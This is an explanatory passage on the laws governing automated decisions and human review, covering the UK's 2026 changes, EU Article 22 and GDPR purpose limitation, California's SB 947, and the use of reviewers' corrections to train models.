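The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They must also follow the rest of data protection law, including the requirement to treat people fairly.

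This moves human review from before the decision to after it. An insurer can let a model refuse a claim, but the customer can then ask for a person to reconsider it.

The old restrictions remain, in a modified form, for decisions based even partly on sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can automate such decisions if the person explicitly consents. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest in using the data. So a British benefits office could more easily automate a decision about a claimant's savings than one about their disability.

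The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Ministers can specify when involvement counts as meaningful, through regulations that Parliament has to approve. They could use this power to rule out quick approvals, or to accept forms of involvement that courts might otherwise find too weak. The duty could therefore become stricter or looser without a new Act.

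### Corroboration in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, the law will require a person to corroborate certain dismissals and disciplinary measures that employers base on automated systems.

Corroborating a finding ordinarily means supporting it with other evidence. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for leaving early because their badge left the building at 3 p.m. A manager who rereads the badge record has only repeated the software's check. Camera footage or a colleague's account might give the manager a fact the software lacked, such as that the worker had lent someone the badge.

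Requiring reviewers to corroborate a decision with evidence of their own is more useful than requiring them to approve it, because human review is most likely to improve on a good model when reviewers have such evidence. Finding it takes longer than signing a form, so the requirement is easier to justify for dismissals, which are serious and fairly rare, than for every routine decision.

### Whether good performance can end the duty

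None of these four laws sets an error rate below which an organisation can stop human review. Article 14 applies for as long as a high-risk system is in use. The UK's safeguards apply to every significant automated decision, and SB 947's duty depends on what the employer is doing to the worker. Article 22 has exceptions, but a model does not qualify for one just by being accurate.

The kind of review can still change. An organisation that starts with a person approving every decision can switch to reviewing decisions only on appeal if an EU exception applies, or at any time in the UK for most decisions that do not use sensitive data. It can also change how it supervises an AI system as the system's risks change. Good test results may help it show that a new arrangement is safe enough, but it can never drop the duties that remain.

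The lack of an accuracy test also means that a bad model can be legal. If the invented agency were in the UK and used no sensitive data, the rules on automated decisions would not stop it from letting its model decide all 100,000 claims at launch, with 5,000 errors. Other laws might, particularly if the errors fell mainly on one group. In an EU country without an authorising law, the same agency would need officials to take part in every decision two years after launch, even though their involvement would by then more than double the errors. Neither set of rules reliably requires human review where it would prevent the most errors.

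A legislature could allow an agency to automate one kind of claim for three years and renew the permission only if a random, blind audit showed that wrong refusals were rare. Automation would end by default if the agency failed to produce the audit. Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals is also temporary, but it sets no error rate.

The European Commission has proposed making it easier to automate decisions, but without making this depend on an accuracy test. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban in Article 22. Governments in the Council of the EU appeared less keen. An early compromise draft left the change out, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on the wider reform in October 2026 and still has to negotiate with the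 European Parliament. Until a reform becomes law, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Using review records to train the model

Temporary review depends on using officials' corrections to improve the model, but the records contain personal data. In the earlier invented example, the warehouse worker gave the agency a bank statement to claim a benefit. Training a model on that statement is a further use, which the GDPR restricts through the principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and can't later use it in ways incompatible with them.

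The agency could state from the start that it uses reviewed claims to train and test its benefit model. It would also need a legal basis for this use, usually its public task under national law, and a further justification for any health data. Saying only that it uses data to "improve services" would not be specific enough.

If the agency had not stated this purpose when it collected the claims, it would have to consider whether training was compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors: the link between the purposes, the context in which the agency collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. The agency doesn't need this test if people have consented to the new use or a suitable law permits it.

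Testing the benefit model on past claims is probably the easiest use to justify, because the agency needs to know whether it is deciding claims correctly. Training the same model to decide the same benefit is also closely related to the original purpose. Training a new fraud model would be harder to justify, since it could lead to accusations against people who had only asked for help. Giving the records to a supplier to build a product for other customers would be harder still. Claimants had to hand over their bank statements to get an income, and most would not expect a company to use them this way.

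Replacing names with numbers would help protect claimants, but the GDPR would still cover the records as long as the agency could link each number to a person. The planned reform will probably not change this. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names this way.

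The agency should also use no more data than it needs. Choosing the 15,000 most useful claims for labelling fits this requirement better than keeping 100,000 in case they become useful. The agency can set separate time limits for different uses, since it may need a claim for an appeal after the training is finished. It can sometimes pass on what an official has learned to the model without using personal data. The instruction about back pay, for example, contains nothing about the warehouse worker.

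These limits may loosen. The Commission proposed broadening the definition of scientific research and making it easier to reuse data for research. EDRi (2026) warned that companies developing commercial AI could take advantage of both changes. The early Council draft dropped the broader definition. But the Council's October text would presume that organisations have a legitimate interest in using personal data to train and run AI, according to *AI* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb. The group strongly opposes this provision and describes it as having almost no limits.

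Even if the presumption becomes law, it may help an insurer or a ride-hailing company more than a benefit agency. Under the current GDPR, public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests when carrying out their official tasks, so the invented agency would still need a basis in public law unless the final reform changed that rule too.

Review records also contain personal data about the reviewers. A log that shows how many decisions each official overrides and how long each review takes can help the agency find people who need training or judge which labels to trust. Using the log to discipline officials is a different purpose, which the agency would have to justify separately. If software dismissed an official for overriding too few decisions, without meaningful human involvement in the dismissal, the official could also rely on Article 22.
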